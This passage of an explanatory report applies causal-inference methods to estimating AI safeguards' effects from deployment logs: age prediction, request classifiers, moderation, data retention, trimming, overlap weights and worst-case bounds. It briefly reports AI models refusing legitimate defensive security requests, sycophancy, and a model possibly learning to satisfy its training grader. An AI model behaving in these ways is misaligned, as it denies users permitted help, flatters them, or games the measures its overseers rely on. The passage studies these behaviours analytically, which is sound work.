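Age restrictions also follow a rule, but providers often do not know a user's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and the user's stated age. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT applies protections that reduce exposure to content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI also defaults to a safer experience when it is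 unsure of someone's age.

Users who state at sign-up that they are under 18 get the protections automatically, so their propensity is 1. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the company removes the protections for adults who prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, and stops predicting their age, so their propensity is 0. For everyone else, getting the protections depends on the age prediction.

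The log does not identify any teenagers who lack the protections. Some exist, because the model mistakes some teenagers for adults, but the log lists them as adults. The model also mistakes some adults for teenagers, so the log contains adults both with and without the protections. Comparing these adults would estimate the effect on adults, which may be quite different from the effect on teenagers. The comparison would also be subject to selection bias, since the misjudged adults most bothered by the restrictions are the most likely to verify their age and leave the group. Outcomes are less of a problem here, because the usage records that Williams and colleagues graded were ordinary consumer chats.

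Age prediction also complicates the choice of covariates. OpenAI lists the general topics a person talks about among the signals it may use to predict age, and its predictions can change over time. The protections affect what a user can discuss, which may affect the next prediction. If an account already has the protections, last month's topics are therefore partly a result of the safeguard. Adjusting for those topics could remove some of the effect the analyst wants to measure, but without them the analyst could miss the reason the account kept its protections.

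Access to age prediction also depended on country for a time. When OpenAI announced the rollout in January 2026, it said the feature would reach the European Union some weeks later. Until then, EU accounts could not get protections through a prediction, though teenagers who stated their age already had them. A structural violation of positivity can therefore end on a known date.

Other classifiers screen individual requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in under 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data.

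That figure measures how often the safeguard acted, not how much harm it prevented. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and acknowledged that they catch some harmless requests. To measure the harm prevented, an analyst would need to know how Fable 5 would have answered each flagged request, but the log contains only Opus 4.8's reply. Flagged requests have a propensity of 1 and the rest have a propensity of 0, so the positivity violation is structural.

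The missing comparison matters mainly for flagged sessions. If no classifier fired, the session went as it would have without classifiers, provided that users didn't change their questions because they knew about the classifiers. Under that assumption, the effect on unflagged sessions is zero, and no data are needed to estimate it. Since less than 5% of sessions are flagged, the classifiers' average effect across all sessions on any yes-or-no outcome is smaller than 5 percentage points in either direction.

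An average across all sessions is weak evidence about particular users, though. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. A biologist could have triggered the fallback in nearly every session, leaving the log with almost no examples of Fable 5 answering their questions.

Thresholds also change between releases. Anthropic reported in a later system card that Fable 5.1 would let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, but that its safeguards were otherwise meant to block the same exchanges as Fable 5's. The logs may therefore include these requests both with and without the safeguard. But the model also changed, so a difference in outcomes could come from either the model or the safeguard.

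### Safeguards that developers choose

Software developers who build on OpenAI's models decide whether to filter content. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free Moderation API, which scores text and images for harmful content, but suggests that developers may prefer to build their own filter. Developers also decide how to respond to a high score, and might block the content, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account.

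These developers resemble group B. Anyone can opt in, so if some kind of developer has no moderated conversations, that is usually a practical violation of positivity. Voice applications are an exception because OpenAI's current moderation model does not classify audio. They can use it only if the developer first turns speech into text.

A more serious obstacle is that OpenAI could not see filters that developers run on their own computers, so conversations that pass through them would look unfiltered. Suppose that the harm rate is 3.0% without a filter and 1.5% with one, as in group B, and that half of the apparently unfiltered conversations pass through a private filter. Their recorded harm rate would be 2.25%. Comparing them with the conversations known to be filtered would then give an effect of −0.75 points, half the true effect of −1.5 points.

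OpenAI may also be unable to observe the outcome. In the invented month, harm means that a harmful answer reaches the user. OpenAI's records can contain the answer its model produced, but if a developer then blocks that answer in their own system, only the developer's records would show what the user saw. OpenAI also retains no customer content from calls to the moderation endpoint, which makes it harder to match a moderation check to the answer that was checked.

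Counting users is also difficult. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user. Without these codes, an analyst may be unable to tell whether a thousand conversations from one application came from a thousand people or from one. If the analyst treats the conversations as independent, the reported interval for the safeguard's effect could be far too narrow.

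### Conversations that leave no record

In group C the firms lacked the safeguard but the log recorded their outcomes. Real contracts often do the reverse, leaving the safeguard on and removing the record. Let R be 1 if the log holds what a grader needs to judge a conversation, and 0 otherwise. Estimating the effect for customers with covariates x then requires

P(R = 1 | X = x, T = t) > 0 for both t = 0 and t = 1,

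in addition to positivity. Even a randomised safeguard fails this condition if the customer's agreement rules out a record. If the firms in group C had such an agreement, their 1.0% harm rate would disappear from the table, and the log would contain neither of their outcomes.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. Approved customers can have the content of their conversations excluded from these logs through "zero data retention" or a similar arrangement called "modified abuse monitoring". Customers who want OpenAI to store their data in Canada, Japan, India or most other regions outside the United States must first have one of these arrangements. An analysis of the remaining logs would therefore underrepresent customers who need their data kept in their own country, as banks and public bodies often do.

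Anthropic changed its data retention rules twice in 2026. In June, it began to require 30 days of retention, including from organisations that previously had zero data retention. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that this is because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests, so checking each one and then discarding it is not enough. Estimating a safeguard's effect has the same problem. If the harm is a pattern across 200 conversations, grading them one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, whether or not the safeguard was on.

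The requirement later became a default with exceptions. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Real-time safety classifiers still apply to all traffic, so these customers have the safeguard, but their conversations aren't stored and there is no text to grade.

The arrangement is an interim step toward a system in which the customer can hold the records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of data that can stay in the customer's own cloud account, with warnings going to the customer's staff. More than 100 customers, in industries such as finance, health care and law, helped develop it. This system would improve on zero retention because records of the outcomes would exist. But a study of a safeguard's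 effect might need permission from each firm, and the firms that agreed could differ from those that refused.

Logs that record only what a classifier flags can be more misleading than no logs at all. For certain customers and models, OpenAI reserves the right to use "safety retention", which stores content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation. Such a log contains no unflagged conversations, so an analyst who used it to test the classifier would find no missed harm, even if the classifier had missed some. Under "private retention", OpenAI may keep flagged content together with a sample of requests for automated review. If that sample is random, an analyst can use it to estimate how often harm goes unflagged.

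Deleting conversation text after 30 days also means that a developer that improves its definition of harm in November cannot apply the new definition to conversations from August. It can only compare the old scores with new ones, which measure different things.

### Safeguards assigned by chance

OpenAI's A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, provide the comparison that its other records lack. OpenAI used early A/B tests to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, in gpt-5-main, the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning. Sycophancy was less common than in the most recent version of GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. As in group A, random assignment ensures positivity within the test.

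On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. This roughly agrees with the A/B figures, which makes the overall result more believable, but the fixed test does not measure how common sycophancy is in conversations with real users.

The A/B test still measures the effect of replacing GPT-4o with gpt-5-main. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 against sycophancy by scoring responses and using the scores as a reward, but the new model differed in many other ways, so the test cannot isolate the effect of that training. If OpenAI measured the result with a grader similar to the one used in training, the model may also have learned to produce what that grader scores highly, and the true improvement would be smaller than the measured one.

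OpenAI called the measurement preliminary and gave no margins of error, so the gap between 69% and 75% could be noise. These percentages are also relative reductions, so they don't show which group gained more in absolute terms. If sycophancy had appeared in 4% of responses to free users and 2% of responses to paid users, free users would have gained more, with a reduction of 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.5. The system card has no corresponding figure for developers who use the API, so the effect for them is unknown unless we assume it resembles the effect for ChatGPT users.

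### OpenAI's before-and-after figures

OpenAI's best-known claims about safety in real use rest on a comparison over time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to ChatGPT's default model to 3 October 2025 and compares it with the version of 15 August. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that responses falling short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common in production traffic. The same post includes two other kinds of measurement, one using difficult test conversations and one using clinicians' ratings:

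| Type of conversation | Share of all messages | Fall in production traffic, against August GPT-5 | Fall on automated tests, against August GPT-5 | Fall in clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 65% | about 90% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.05% | 65% | about 60% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.03% | about 80% | about 95% | 42% |

All of these figures show an improvement, which is good evidence that the new model responds better. The size of the improvement is much less certain. The clinicians' figures use an older model as the baseline, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

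The production figures are the only ones that concern ordinary use, and they have no untreated group from the same period. If date counts as a covariate, the propensity is 0 before the update and 1 afterwards. An analyst can leave out the date, but then has to assume that the August model would have done equally well on the conversations of both periods. Let Y be 1 if a response falls short, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be the outcomes with and without the update. The change in the log is

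E(Y | after) − E(Y | before) = E(Y(1) − Y(0) | after) + ( E(Y(0) | after) − E(Y(0) | before) ).

The first term on the right is the update's effect on the later conversations, and the second is drift, the change that would have happened anyway. Suppose the recorded rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, a drop of 65%. If the August model would have failed in only 7% of the later conversations, perhaps because fewer people in crisis were writing, then drift lowered the rate from 10% to 7% and the update lowered it from 7% to 3.5%, a reduction of 50%. If drift instead raised the rate, the update reduced it by more than 65%, and we cannot tell from the log which of these happened.

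Besides the update, OpenAI gave users more access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks in long sessions, and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Rerouting complicates the analysis most. If the production figures cover all of ChatGPT, some of the improvement may come from moving conversations between models. If they cover only the default model, rerouting may have changed which conversations that model received. Hotlines and reminders could also have changed how people continued a conversation, and so how hard it was to respond well.

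When real cases are rare, false alarms can strongly affect the measured failure rate. A share of 0.01% is 100 messages in a million. If a detector finds 90 of these and wrongly flags 500 others, and the model responds badly to 20% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, the recorded failure rate is 28 out of 590, or 4.7%. If the developer then loosens the detector so that it produces 1,000 false alarms, the rate falls to 38 out of 1,090, or 3.5%, a drop of 27% with no change in the model. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can strongly affect figures for such rare events, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It does not report whether the same detector covered both periods.

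Fixed tests avoid both drift and rarity. Both versions of the model answer the same messages, so every message has an outcome with and without the update. However, the choice of messages can bias the comparison. OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models did not handle well. Two equally good models might each fail on a fifth of all messages, independently of each other. On a test made only of the older model's failures, the older model would fail every time and the newer one a fifth of the time, which would look like an 80% reduction in failures.

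The addendum contains some evidence of this. Failures fell by 90% and 95% on the tests for mental health and emotional reliance, which did not exist when the August model launched, and by 47% and 44% on two self-harm tests that did. Selection may explain part of the gap, but the update could also have helped more with the newly tested problems, where the August model had done worst. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

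Kirgis and colleagues warn against making causal claims without an experiment. Their warning concerned logs of AI agents on benchmark tasks, not user traffic, but it applies closely to such figures. The case for caution is stronger with user traffic, because an evaluator can rerun a benchmark task under different conditions but cannot put the same person through the same crisis twice. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking automated labels against human judgement on examples that were not used to design the labels. An evaluator should then report how common a behaviour is and estimate its link to outcomes with statistical controls.

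They also warn that a causal estimate can be biased if the evaluator does not account for both false positives and false negatives in the labels. Such errors can hide a real improvement or produce a false one. If the true failure rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, but the grader caught only 90% of failures and wrongly marked 5% of good responses as failures, the recorded rate would fall from 13.5% to 8.0%, making a 65% reduction look like 41%. Errors of this size are plausible, since even the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

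OpenAI's wording is more careful on self-harm than on mental health, where it credits the update alone. On self-harm, it reports that it "observed" a 65% reduction as it rolled out additional safeguards alongside the improved model, which is a claim that a before-and-after comparison can support.

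## What question is answered when groups without a comparison are dropped or down-weighted?

Dropping users who lack a comparison changes the estimand to the safeguard's effect among the users who remain. In the invented month, leaving out the exempt firms (group C) gives an average effect over consumers and developers of −1.17 / 0.9 = −1.30 points, plus or minus 0.11. Standard methods also remove or down-weight the developers in group B, who have few monitored conversations. This makes the estimates more precise, but they describe little more than the effect on consumers.

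### Trimming extreme propensities

Trimming removes every case whose propensity score is close to 0 or 1. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, looked for the cutoff that gives the most precise average effect among the remaining cases. Removing cases shrinks the sample, which reduces precision, but it also takes out the noisiest comparisons. If outcomes vary equally everywhere, the best choice is to keep propensities between α and 1 − α, where α solves

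1/(α(1 − α)) = 2 × the average of 1/(e(X)(1 − e(X))) over the cases kept.

The quantity 1/(e(1 − e)) measures how noisy a comparison is at a given propensity. It is 4 in group A, 51 in B and infinite in C. If the analyst keeps only A, the right-hand side is 8 and α is about 0.146, which excludes both B and C. Crump and colleagues found that keeping propensities from 0.1 to 0.9 comes close to the best choice for many distributions, and the published version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), calls this range a rule of thumb. Here that range also leaves only A, with an effect of −1.20 points, plus or minus 0.06.

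The rule of thumb can fail badly for safeguards. If a service turned on a monitor for a random 5% of all conversations, every propensity would be 0.05, and the rule would discard the whole experiment, even though it is a good one. The formula would keep all the data, because no comparison is noisier than the average.

Trimming can greatly improve precision when overlap is very poor. Crump and colleagues applied their method to a well-known data set on job training, in which most of the untrained people were very different from the trainees. The method kept 312 of 2,675 people and reduced the variance by a factor of 160,000 compared with estimating the effect for everyone. Most researchers had used these data to estimate the effect on the trainees only. Compared with that estimate, which is a fairer baseline, trimming reduced the variance by 60%.

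The choice of cutoff can change the estimate substantially. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, compared medical spending by white and Hispanic Americans with similar health and backgrounds. The estimated gap was $611 when they kept people with propensity scores from 0.01 to 0.99, $1,326 from 0.05 to 0.95 and $1,171 from 0.1 to 0.9. In the invented month, raising the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.1 removes the developers and changes the estimate from −1.30 to −1.20.

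It can also be hard to say whom a trimmed estimate describes. Here it describes consumers, but with many covariates it might describe "conversations with an estimated propensity between 0.1 and 0.9", a group that a policy could not name. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) adds that the group depends on the sample, since a new sample would give new estimated propensities. It also shows that trimming corresponds to a policy for the whole population that changes treatment only for people who could plausibly have been either treated or untreated. In the invented month, that policy would monitor all consumers or none, and leave developers and exempt firms unmonitored in both cases. The difference between monitoring all consumers and monitoring none is 7,200 harmful conversations, or 0.72 points across all traffic.

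### Overlap weights

Overlap weights reduce the influence of extreme propensities gradually, without a cutoff. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky weight each case by its probability of receiving the treatment it did not receive:

- 1 − e(X) for a monitored conversation
- e(X) for an unmonitored conversation

| Group | Weight, monitored | Weight, unmonitored | Weighted total in each arm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
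| A, consumers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 150,000 | 96% |
| B, developers | 0.98 | 0.02 | 5,880 | 4% |
| C, exempt firms | no data | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Both arms now contain the same mix of users. The weighted harm rate is 0.83% with the monitor and 2.04% without it, so the effect is −1.21 points, again plus or minus 0.06.

Overlap weights average the effect τ(X) with weight e(X)(1 − e(X)), which is largest when the propensity e(X) is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1. The average is therefore still defined when positivity fails for some groups, as long as it holds for others. If positivity fails for everyone, as in a log of Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards that recorded approval status, every weight is zero and the average is undefined.

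Li and colleagues prove that overlap weights have the smallest large-sample variance of any weights of this kind if outcomes have the same variance everywhere. Overlap weights never exceed 1, whereas inverse-probability weights have no upper limit. When Li and colleagues compared white and Asian Americans with inverse-probability weights, one Asian woman with a very high body mass index accounted for almost a third of the total weight of 1,446 people. With overlap weights, nobody accounted for more than 0.09%. The estimated spending gap fell from $2,253 to $1,274, and its standard error fell from $735 to $226. The two estimates describe different populations, so the smaller standard error does not make $1,274 a better estimate of the gap that inverse-probability weighting estimates.

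The population with overlap can be worth studying for its own sake. In medicine, it may consist of patients whose doctors disagree about treatment, and Li and colleagues argue that research is most needed for these patients. But in a deployment log, a propensity near 0.5 may only mean that an engineer chose to monitor half of the traffic. If the service had monitored a random tenth of consumer conversations, the overlap estimate would have been −1.23 points, even though the monitor's effect on each group would not have changed.

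### Effects on the treated and on the untreated

The effect on the treated, −1.21 points, needs no trimming or down-weighting. To estimate it by weighting, the analyst leaves the monitored conversations as they are and gives each unmonitored one the weight e(X)/(1 − e(X)), which is 1 in A, about 0.02 in B and 0 in C. The exempt firms therefore drop out, and the estimate does not depend on how the monitor would affect them.

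The only positivity requirement, e(X) < 1, fails for users who always have a safeguard, such as teenagers who give their age when they sign up for ChatGPT.

The effect on the untreated, −1.15 + 0.144 × τ_C points, has the opposite requirement, e(X) > 0, which C violates.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, offer substitutes for both effects when positivity fails. These need caution because they trim or down-weight only one arm. For the effect on the untreated, a cutoff of 0.05 would leave only consumers in the monitored arm but everyone in the unmonitored arm. The difference would be 0.80% − 2.28% = −1.48 points, which is not the monitor's effect in any population because the two arms contain different mixes of users. Even if the monitor did nothing, the same formula would give −0.28 points. Removing B and C from both arms avoids this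 problem and gives −1.20 points for unmonitored consumers.

### Shifting the probability of treatment

The average effect compares monitoring everyone with monitoring no one, and a service may not be considering either. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, proposes asking what would happen if treatment became somewhat more or less likely. The method multiplies each person's odds of treatment by a chosen number δ, which changes the propensity e to

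q = δe / (δe + 1 − e).

With δ = 1.5, a propensity of 25% becomes 33%, and one of 5% becomes 7.3%. A propensity of 0 or 1 stays where it is, so the method needs no positivity condition. It still needs consistency and no unmeasured confounding. In the invented month, it gives these harm rates across all traffic:

| Odds multiplied by | Consumers monitored | Developers monitored | Exempt firms monitored | Overall harm rate |
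|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.20% |
| 1 (no change) | 50% | 2% | 0% | 1.83% |
| 2 | 67% | 4% | 0% | 1.70% |
| 10 | 91% | 17% | 0% | 1.47% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.03% |

These rates describe all 1,000,000 conversations, including C's, but they apply only if the firms keep their exemption. As δ grows, the estimate depends more on B's 6,000 monitored conversations, so it becomes less precise.

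A slight increase in everyone's odds of being monitored changes each propensity in proportion to e(1 − e), the same quantity that overlap weights use. The overlap estimate, −1.21 points, is therefore the average effect on the conversations that such an increase would add to the monitored group. This supports Li and colleagues' suggestion that people in the overlap population may be the most responsive to a change in policy.

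Kennedy concedes that incremental effects are often more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how harm would change with the amount of monitoring, but are less useful for deciding who should be monitored. Bonvini and colleagues reply that many real policies can only change the probability of treatment. They give the example of a travel subsidy for people on probation, which might raise attendance at treatment but could not guarantee it. Similarly, the service might email developers to encourage them to opt in to a monitor. The estimate would then be right only if the new volunteers resembled the existing ones on everything relevant that the log doesn't record.

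Modified treatment policies extend this idea to safeguards with adjustable settings by changing each case's actual setting according to a rule. Suppose each customer chose a threshold, the risk score at which the monitor blocks an answer. A policy could lower every threshold by 10%, so that 0.80 became 0.72. For a customer at 0.80, positivity would then require similar customers with thresholds near 0.72, but not at every possible threshold.

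Even a small change to one setting can fall outside the range of the data when that setting is correlated with others. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, studied seven kinds of pesticide and high blood pressure among 259 women in California. Cutting exposure to all seven by up to 20% kept at least 97% of the women within the range of the data, but cutting only neonicotinoids by 5% put a quarter of them outside it, because exposure to several of the pesticides rose and fell together. Customers who choose a strict setting for one filter may also choose strict settings for the others, leaving few customers with one strict filter and several loose ones.

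The standard analysis found lower risk for neonicotinoid cuts of 8% or more. When Koo and colleagues instead set limits on the outcomes outside the range of the data, the results for cuts of 12% or more were also consistent with no effect. The apparent benefit of the larger cuts therefore depended on extrapolation.

### The dispute over changing the question

Koo and colleagues object that changing the estimand changes the scientific question, and that the new question may not be worth answering. Crump and colleagues partly accept this objection. They write that it would be difficult to argue, in general, that their trimmed population is of intrinsic interest, and they "will not attempt to do so". They see the average effect in that population as a useful summary when the data cannot support a precise estimate for everyone.

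Their main defence is an analogy with randomised experiments, which often use unrepresentative volunteers because a sound comparison among them is more useful than an unsound one among everybody. They add that a smaller population is enough to find out whether a treatment harms or helps anyone. They also recommend reporting the precise estimate alongside the imprecise one for the full population. That advice works for group B, whose effect can be estimated imprecisely, but not for group C, because the log gives no estimate for the full population when C is included.

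Li and colleagues question whether the average effect should get its usual priority. It can describe a change that nobody would make, such as giving a drug to patients it is known to harm. The people in a data set also may not form a natural population.

Simulations seem to support both sides. Liu and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets of 2,000 people with poor overlap. When the propensity model was correct, 95% intervals for the average effect, the effect on the treated and the effect on the untreated contained the true value too rarely. Intervals for all the alternatives, including trimming and overlap weights, contained it about 95% of the time. When the model was wrong, most intervals contained the true value too rarely.

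In simulations of modified treatment policies, Koo and colleagues found that intervals computed after trimming contained the original effect in 37% of cases with 500 observations and 5% with 5,000. Intervals from a standard method that assumed positivity contained it in 59% to 97% of cases, depending on the setting. Their own method, which bounds the original effect, produced intervals that contained it in at least 95% of cases.

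These results are compatible because the two teams checked the intervals against different effects. Liu and colleagues compared each estimate with the true effect in its own population. Trimming also did well by that standard in Koo and colleagues' simulations, where its intervals contained the true effect 91% to 97% of the time. They contained the effect in the original population less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around a different number. Similarly, the trimmed interval in the invented month runs from −1.26 to −1.14 points and already excludes −1.30, the effect among consumers and developers together.

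Resolving the dispute therefore requires knowing how much the effect differs between the people kept and the people dropped, and whether the decision concerns the people dropped. If the monitor had the same effect on everyone, every method would give the same answer, but the log can't show whether C resembles the rest. The second point is often easier to settle. Nobody proposes giving teenage protections to adults who have proved their age, so leaving them out doesn't matter for the decision. The exempt firms, however, are unmonitored because of a contract that the service could renegotiate. If the service is deciding whether to do that, dropping C removes the people the decision concerns.

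### Which decision each answer serves

| Decision | Matching quantity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep the monitor where it runs now | Effect on the treated | −1.21 points |
| Whether to monitor all consumers | Effect after trimming | −1.20 points |
| Whether to encourage slightly more monitoring | Effect with overlap weights | −1.21 points per added conversation |
| Whether to require monitoring for all but exempt firms | Incremental effect with unlimited odds | Overall harm falls from 1.83% to 1.03% |
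| Whether to monitor every conversation | Effect on the untreated | −1.15 + 0.144 × τ_C points |
| Whether to end the firms' exemption | Effect in C | τ_C, unknown |

All three estimates rest almost entirely on the same consumer conversations, so the similarity of −1.20 and −1.21 is not independent confirmation. The estimates would agree just as closely if the monitor had no effect for firms.

Using −1.20 for the wrong decision can be a small mistake or a serious one. Applied to all 694,000 unmonitored conversations, it predicts about 8,300 fewer harmful ones. The log supports an estimate of about 8,000 fewer among consumers and developers, plus whatever the monitor would prevent among the firms in C. The totals are close because −1.20 understates the effect on developers, which offsets its overstatement of the effect on the firms. For the firms alone, a reduction of 1.20 is impossible because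 it is larger than their entire harm rate.

Liu and colleagues advise analysts to choose one main estimand before seeing the results, based on the question and on what they know about who could have received the treatment, and to treat any others as supplementary. An analyst of a safeguard should also name the groups that the estimate leaves out.

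## How tightly can the effect be bounded when one group was never treated?

An analyst can keep the exempt firms (group C) in the average, rather than dropping them, and report the range of average effects consistent with the log. Statisticians call this partial identification. The width of the range depends on what the analyst assumes about C's harm rate with the monitor running, which nobody has observed.

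### Worst-case bounds

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, keep the assumptions of consistency and no unmeasured confounding. They replace positivity with a much weaker condition, that every outcome lies between 0 and 1. The analyst picks a threshold c. Cases with a propensity of c or less count as having no usable treated comparison, and cases with a propensity of 1 − c or more count as having no usable untreated one. The derivation then takes three steps:

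1. Split the average outcome with treatment, E(Y(1)), into a part from cases with e(X) > c and a part from the rest. Split E(Y(0)) in the same way at 1 − c.
2. Estimate the parts that have comparisons from the log, and call their difference ψ(c).
3. Replace the remaining averages, which the log cannot supply, with the extreme values 0 and 1.

This gives

ψ(c) − P(e(X) ≥ 1 − c) ≤ average effect ≤ ψ(c) + P(e(X) ≤ c).

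The distance between the two ends, the identification gap, is the share of cases without a comparison.

In the invented month, with c = 0, only C lacks a comparison. Monitored outcomes in A and B contribute 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.93%. Unmonitored outcomes in all three groups contribute 2.20%, so ψ(0) is −1.27 points, which would be the average effect if the monitor removed all harm in C. If every monitored conversation in C were harmful, the average effect would be +8.73 points. The range is 10 points wide because C has 10% of the traffic, and a longer log would not narrow it.

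Older bounds by Charles Manski and James Robins also drop the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. For the invented month, they run from −31.9 to +68.1 points. Such bounds always include zero, so they can never show whether a safeguard helps. The bounds of Susmann and colleagues can exclude zero, but only because they assume that the comparisons in A and B have no unmeasured confounding.

Raising c treats groups with little comparison data as if they had none. At c = 0.05, this would include group B, and the range would grow to between −1.72 and +38.28 points, which is far too wide to justify removing a sampling error of about 0.1 points. A higher threshold helps only when the cases it treats this way are few and very noisy. Susmann and colleagues let the analyst try many thresholds, widen all the intervals to account for the choice, and keep the narrowest. With 162 combinations of settings,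 the intervals extend only about 2.1 standard errors instead of 1.96.

In their main simulation, a tenth of people had propensities below 2% or above 98%, and the true effect was 22.7 points. They compared the bounds with the usual 95% interval from a doubly robust estimator, using 5,000 data sets for each sample size. They also ran a harder version, keeping only data sets in which at least one person had a weight above 100.

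| Data sets | People in each | Average width, bounds | Average width, doubly robust | Effect detected, bounds | Effect detected, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an extreme weight | 100 | 46 points | 190 points | 49% | 3% |
| With an extreme weight | 1,000 | 17 points | 135 points | 100% | 31% |
| All | 100 | 51 points | 52 points | 34% | 51% |
| All | 1,000 | 19 points | 90 points | 100% | 57% |

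The bounds contained the true effect in 97% to 99% of data sets. The doubly robust interval was typically narrower than its average width suggests. Among all data sets of 1,000 people, the median widths were almost equal, at 20 and 19 points, but in a large minority one extreme weight widened the doubly robust interval to the whole possible range. Many analysts would have truncated such weights, so the comparison somewhat favors the bounds.

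The method also worked on a medical data set of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart within a day of admission. The doubly robust interval for the effect on 30-day survival ran from −100 to +100 points. The bounds ran from −10 to −3, which suggests that the catheter lowered survival. In data on whether state legislators answered an email, only 7% of the legislators were in the "treated" group (black legislators). The bounds there ran from −34 to +40 points, wider than the doubly robust interval, because too many legislators lacked a good comparison.

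### Why rare harms make these bounds weak

In both the simulated population and the invented month, a tenth of people had no good comparison. The bounds succeeded in the simulation because the effect was 22.7 points, whereas the effect in the invented month is just over 1 point.

For a safeguard that reduces harm, the range excludes zero only if ψ(c) is below −P(e(X) ≤ c). The share of traffic from the group without a treated comparison must therefore be smaller than the size of the effect ψ(c). If C shrank while A and B kept their relative proportions, C would have to fall below about 1.3% of traffic before we could conclude from the worst-case range that the monitor helps on average.

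A better monitor would not solve this, because a safeguard cannot prevent more harm than there is. If 2.2% of conversations are harmful without the monitor, any never-treated group with more than 2.2% of traffic keeps zero in the range of possible effects, even if the monitor prevents all harm in the other groups. If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a never-treated group with 0.01% of traffic would be enough to keep zero in the range.

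The sign of the overall effect is easier to determine for common outcomes. Kireyev found a 16.6-point drop in continued use after short refusals. If the average effect outside an exempt group were that large, the overall effect would still be a drop even if the exempt group had a tenth of the traffic.

### The cap from C's own records

Because C's harm rate is 1.0%, the monitor could lower it by at most 1 percentage point but could in principle raise it by 99. Nearly all of the worst-case range therefore consists of implausibly large increases in harm.

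If the monitor does not raise C's average harm rate, then τ_C, the effect in C, lies between −1 and 0, and the average effect lies between −1.27 and −1.17 points. Manski studied assumptions of this kind in 1997 under the name "monotone treatment response". With sampling error included, the interval runs from about −1.37 to −1.07. Under this assumption, uncertainty about C widens the interval no more than sampling error does.

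The same cap helps the service decide whether to end the exemption. Monitoring C could prevent at most 1,000 harmful conversations a month, which the service can weigh against the cost of renegotiating the contracts. The cap depends entirely on the record of C's unmonitored outcomes. If the firms' agreements ruled out any such record, C's harm rates with and without monitoring could each be anything from 0% to 100%, and the average effect could be anywhere from −11.17 to +8.83 points. Assuming that the monitor never adds harm would then make the effect negative, but it could still be anywhere from −11.17 to −1.17 points.

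### Could the monitor add harm?

Under the log's definition of harm, a monitor that only blocks answers could increase harm only through what the user does next. If the definition also included damage from missing help, wrongly blocking an answer could itself be harmful.

Wrong refusals are common in some kinds of work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 real examples from a US college cyber defence competition. Language models refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening systems against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They refused defensive requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to training, where models learn to refuse in response to harmless wording that happens to appear in harmful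 examples.

These studies concern refusals by the model itself, and they measure how often it denied help, not the resulting harm. But they make it conceivable that the monitor would increase harm in C. Suppose C's firms send 10,000 defensive security requests a month, the monitor blocks 40% of them, and one blocked request in five leaves open a weakness that an attacker later exploits. The blocked requests would then lead to 800 additional harms. If the monitor also prevented 600 of C's 1,000 harmful answers, its net effect in C would be +0.2 points.

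Even the narrower definition isn't entirely safe. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused more often when users said they had authorisation. A user who notices this may leave out that context next time, and without the purpose of the request, the model may give a worse answer.

The assumption is also least safe for exempt groups, since a developer may exempt customers because the safeguard interferes with their work. Anthropic lifted its cybersecurity safeguards for approved defenders, the kind of user that Campbell and colleagues studied. If C's firms negotiated their exemption for a similar reason, the analyst should not assume that the monitor would be harmless to them.

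An analyst can look for signs that the assumption is wrong in group A, where the service assigned the monitor at random. If security conversations there were more harmful with the monitor than without it, the assumption would be doubtful for any security firm in C. Finding no such pattern would be only mildly reassuring, because consumers may ask simpler security questions than firms do.

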